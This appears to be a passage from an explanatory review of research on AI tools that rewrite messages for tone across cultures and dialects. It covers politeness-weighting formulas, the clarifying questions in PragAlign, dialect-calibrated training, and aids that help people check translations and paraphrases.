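Navneet and colleagues also tried two methods that don't depend on the model following an instruction. In the first, software tagged the regional expressions in the original, and constraints during generation pushed the model to copy them into the new text. On 200 texts, this reduced erasure by 47% and changed similarity to the original by no more than 2%.

This method protects only the expressions on a list, whether or not the reader will understand them. In the employee's email from Pune, it could keep "kindly", which the employee may want, but also "doubt", which Dan may misread. A developer could add dates to the list, but a rewrite could still keep the word "Thursday" while turning a deadline into a wish, as in "Thursday would be wonderful".

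In the second method, the model wrote five versions of each text and the software chose the one with the highest score:

score = similarity − 0.3 × erasure rate

Suppose one version has a similarity of 0.90 but erases every marker, and another has a similarity of 0.75 and erases none. The first scores 0.60 and the second 0.75, so the software picks the second. Choosing versions this way reduced erasure by 31%. The method can't help when all five versions share a fault, and cosine similarity would often fail to penalise a changed deadline. The score also doesn't measure whether the tone improved, so the unedited original would score 1.

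### Planning for a particular reader

Naming the reader in the prompt improved the Japanese translations that Tenzer and colleagues tested, but it leaves the model to work out how that reader will take each phrase. An older method, described in *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing* (Fu, Fussell and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020), tries to calculate this. The paper cites research in which American speakers considered "May I borrow a pen?" strongly polite, but Japanese speakers rated the same English sentence as almost neutral. An American who wants to sound strongly polite to a Japanese reader would therefore need different words.

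Fu and colleagues treated the politeness of a message as a sum. They listed 18 strategies, such as greeting the reader, thanking them or saying "please", and gave each a weight that could differ between the sender and the receiver:

f_send(S) = a₀ + the sum of aₛ over the strategies s in S

f_rec(S) = b₀ + the sum of bₛ over the strategies s in S

Here S is the set of strategies in a message, aₛ is how much a strategy adds to politeness in the sender's view, and bₛ is how much it adds in the receiver's. The constants a₀ and b₀ are the starting levels for a message with no strategies. If the original contains the set S_in, the software searches for a new set, S_out, that makes this gap as small as possible:

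gap = | f_send(S_in) − f_rec(S_out) |

The aim is for the receiver to perceive the politeness the sender intended, which may mean making the message less polite. A language model then removes the politeness markers that aren't in the plan and inserts the new ones.

The search can also exclude strategies that won't reach the reader. In 2020, Microsoft's translator turned "Could you please proofread this article?" and "Can you proofread this article?" into the same Chinese sentence. Fu and colleagues translated a sample of requests into Chinese and back, and most of those with "please" or "could you" lost the phrase. They therefore barred both phrases from messages that would pass through the translator.

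The table applies their published weights to a request for the figures. The sender and receiver share weights here, so the constants cancel.

| Version | Sum of weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Could you please send the figures by Thursday?" | 0.454 + 0.230 = 0.684 | – |
| What survives translation: "Can you send the figures by Thursday?" | 0.221 | 0.463 |
| With a greeting: "Hi, can you send the figures by Thursday?" | 0.221 + 0.491 = 0.712 | 0.028 |
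| With "by the way" and a hedge: "By the way, can you maybe send the figures by Thursday?" | 0.221 + 0.331 + 0.131 = 0.683 | 0.001 |

The search would choose the last version, which the formula rates as an almost perfect match. Fu and colleagues' system chose the same three strategies when it turned "could you please stop your whining" into "btw, can you maybe stop your whining". But in the last version, "by the way" and "maybe" make Thursday sound optional, and the formula doesn't measure the force of a request.

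In the translation experiment, the method reduced the average gap from 0.43 to 0.21 on a politeness scale from −3 to 3. In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues built a separate set of weights for each of five people and planned messages from each person to each of the others. The average gap fell from 1.01 to 0.12, but they had picked the messages with the largest expected gaps, so everyday messages would leave less room for improvement.

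These gaps are estimates from the formula; nobody asked the receivers how polite the rewrites sounded. The five people were raters from the Stanford Politeness Corpus who all lived in the United States, so the experiment covered differences between individuals more than between cultures.

The examples show that a rewrite can have a small estimated gap and still change the meaning. One message thanked someone for accepting, asked how and when to start, and ended "sorry for the late reply". The rewrite reduced the gap from 1.30 to 0.03, but it began "hi, no problem" and dropped the apology, so the writer sounds as though they are forgiving someone else. In another rewrite, with a gap of 0.01, the system added "good idea" and "sorry" to a simple request for a reply.

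A current language model would insert the politeness markers more naturally, but it would still need information about how the receiver weighs them. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating this from people with a similar background, which brings back the problem of judging individuals by their group.

### Asking the writer first

When the assistant lacks information about the reader, it could ask. *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) describes a system that labels each relevant piece of context before answering a message. The label is "observed" if the user supplied the information, "inferred" if the evidence suggests it, and "unknown" otherwise. The system then asks at most one question, and only if the answer could change the reply.

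The researchers wrote scenarios in pairs to teach the system when to ask. One version contained everything the system needed, and the other left out one decisive fact, such as who else would read the message. Both versions had the same topic, so the system had to learn to ask based on what was missing.

Nine native Chinese speakers ranked three replies for each of ten scenarios, without knowing which method had produced each reply. PragAlign's average rank was 1.61, where 1 is best. Replies written with no preparation averaged 2.31, and those written with a general reminder about relationship, channel and tone averaged 2.08. The speakers ranked PragAlign last 12% of the time. When they objected to a PragAlign reply, it was often because the reply was too long or detailed.

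Three native Japanese speakers judged Japanese versions of the same scenarios, and their rankings showed no significant difference between the methods. PragAlign came first most often, but the direct replies had a slightly better average rank (1.87 against 1.97). With only three judges, the study can't show whether Japanese readers have different preferences or whether the group was too small to reveal the same preference.

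Some of PragAlign's advantage probably came from the answers to its questions, which the other methods didn't have. That is a fair reason to prefer a system that asks questions, but it doesn't show that PragAlign asked the right ones. Zhong and Hachisuka recommend that future work have independent judges assess the questions. They didn't measure how much the questions would annoy a busy user.

The judges saw replies rather than rewrites. A tone rewrite starts from the writer's own draft, so it should need fewer additional facts, and one question might settle most of what is still unclear. The assistant could ask "Would Friday be too late?" about the manager's message, and "Is your doubt a question or an objection?" about the Pune email. But it would ask the second question only if it recognised that "doubt" was ambiguous. If it confidently took the word in its American sense, it would label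 the meaning "observed" and continue without asking.

### Training on more kinds of English

Asking takes the writer's time with every message, whereas training could change the default for everyone. Kou and colleagues found that a model needed a very large number of dialect examples before it began to match the user's variety of English. Training on those examples also made it overdo the match. Its replies in Singlish contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the user's message, and it used some dialect when replying to people who had written in standard English.

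In the same paper, the researchers tried to correct this with what they call calibrated accommodation pairs. Each pair shows the model a better and a worse reply with the same content. There are three kinds of comparison:

- For a dialect user, a reply with about as much dialect as the user's message is better than a standard one.
- For the same user, that reply is also better than one with dialect in every sentence.
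- For a user of standard English, a standard reply is better than one full of dialect.

The table shows the results for OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The first row uses the researchers' convergence score, where 1 means the replies differ as much as the users' requests do. The control model had extra training pairs without dialect, while the "one-sided" model was trained to prefer the dialect reply every time.

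| | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on dialect features not used in training | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Singlish in the reply, relative to the user's message | 0 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| African American English in the reply, relative to the user's message | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words, for users of standard English | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
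| Dialect features per 100 words, after a request for standard English | 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Training on the calibrated pairs brought the amount of Singlish in replies close to the user's own level and kept dialect out of replies to people who hadn't used it. It helped much less with African American English. The first row overstates the calibrated pairs' advantage over the one-sided pairs, because Kou and colleagues had built the one-sided pairs with an older procedure. When they rebuilt those pairs in the same way as the calibrated ones, convergence rose by about as much as it had with the calibrated pairs, but the replies contained ten times as much Singlish as the users' messages.

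The method passed only two of the five tests the researchers set in advance. The last row of the table shows one failure that would be serious in a writing assistant. A Singaporean who asked for standard English, perhaps for a letter to a bank, would still get a dialect feature about every 150 words. The method also raised convergence by only 0.017 on a larger model, Qwen3-8B.

These are again a chatbot's replies. A rewriting tool doesn't have to produce Singlish, but it does have to recognise that the "lah" in a draft serves a purpose and keep it unless the writer wants it removed. The same kind of training might teach this if the better rewrite in each pair kept the marker, but Kou and colleagues didn't try it. They also think speakers should decide whether a model uses their variety, and cite research in which Black Americans wanted a choice.

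### Showing the writer what changed

All these methods will sometimes fail, so the writer also needs a way to notice when they do, such as highlighted edits. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a tool for writing long documents that highlights each edit and asks the writer to confirm it. One participant said the highlighting made it easier to compare versions, but many admitted that they often accepted suggestions without looking closely.

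Highlighting also helps only people who can judge the highlighted words. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little Spanish. Each saw 20 Spanish translations of sentences about COVID-19 and decided whether they were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half were good and half needed correction. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four aids:

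| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| A table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Software made the table of questions by writing questions about the original sentence and answering each one from both the original and the back-translation. It used different colours for matching and differing answers. Every aid except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions. The explanations misled people most often, yet participants rated them as helpful as back-translation and the table. Participants were generally better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones, which is the harder and more important task.

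The highlights marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read, so the result doesn't show that highlighting fails in a language the writer knows. The errors were also factual, and nobody tested the aids on tone. A table of questions could also cover how forceful a message is, though. For the manager's message, one question might be, "What happens if the figures arrive on Friday?" A reader could answer "We miss the filing" from the original, but couldn't answer from the friendlier version.

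Back-translation would reveal only some changes of tone. It should show the "failure to check" that GPT-4.5 added to the Japanese deadline email, because English has words for that. It would be much less likely to show that a Korean verb ending was too familiar, because the English sentence would look the same with any ending.

*PersonaMail* (2026) proposes a different aid that would simulate how a reader from another culture might interpret the draft. This could warn a writer about tone as well as facts, but the study didn't test its email tool across cultures.

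### Can people judge a rewrite in their second language?

The people who rely most on rewrites may find them hardest to check. For *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 15 people who regularly wrote emails in English as a second language. Six had trouble accepting suggested rewrites, mainly because they were unsure of the nuance or tone, and they worried that a suggestion might change their meaning.

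The researchers then built a tool that offered four rewrites at a time, with five aids for choosing among them: a quality score, a translation into the writer's first language, an explanation of the tone, example sentences, and figures on how common a phrase is. Twenty-two Korean students used it to write emails to university staff. They consulted at least one aid for about 75% of their rewrites, and students with weaker English used more aids.

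The students felt more confident with the aids, rating their ability to choose better suggestions at 4.45 out of 5. But that confidence came partly from trusting the software over themselves. One reasoned that "AI probably has a better understanding of English than I do", and six used the quality score to break ties. Another found that having the software rewrite an accepted suggestion raised the score, and repeated this until it passed 90, which gave the software more chances to change the meaning.

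Ten students used the Korean translations to judge the quality of the English, and some relied on them to judge its tone. This is risky because a rewrite might look suitably respectful in Korean only because the translation software used a respectful speech style.

Kim and colleagues found that grammar and fluency improved, but they didn't measure whether the chosen sentences still meant what the students intended. Their examples suggest that this needs checking. One student changed "I need your help and feedback" to "I would appreciate your assistance and opinion", which sounds more polite but no longer says that the help is needed. Another combined parts of two suggestions to change "I figured out that there was a mistake" to "I discovered that there was a miscalculation", which turns an unspecified mistake into an error in calculation.

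The tool showed translations and scores for its suggestions but not for the student's own sentence, and some participants asked for them there too. A student who saw the two Korean translations side by side might notice that "mistake" had become "miscalculation", even without knowing the difference between the English words.
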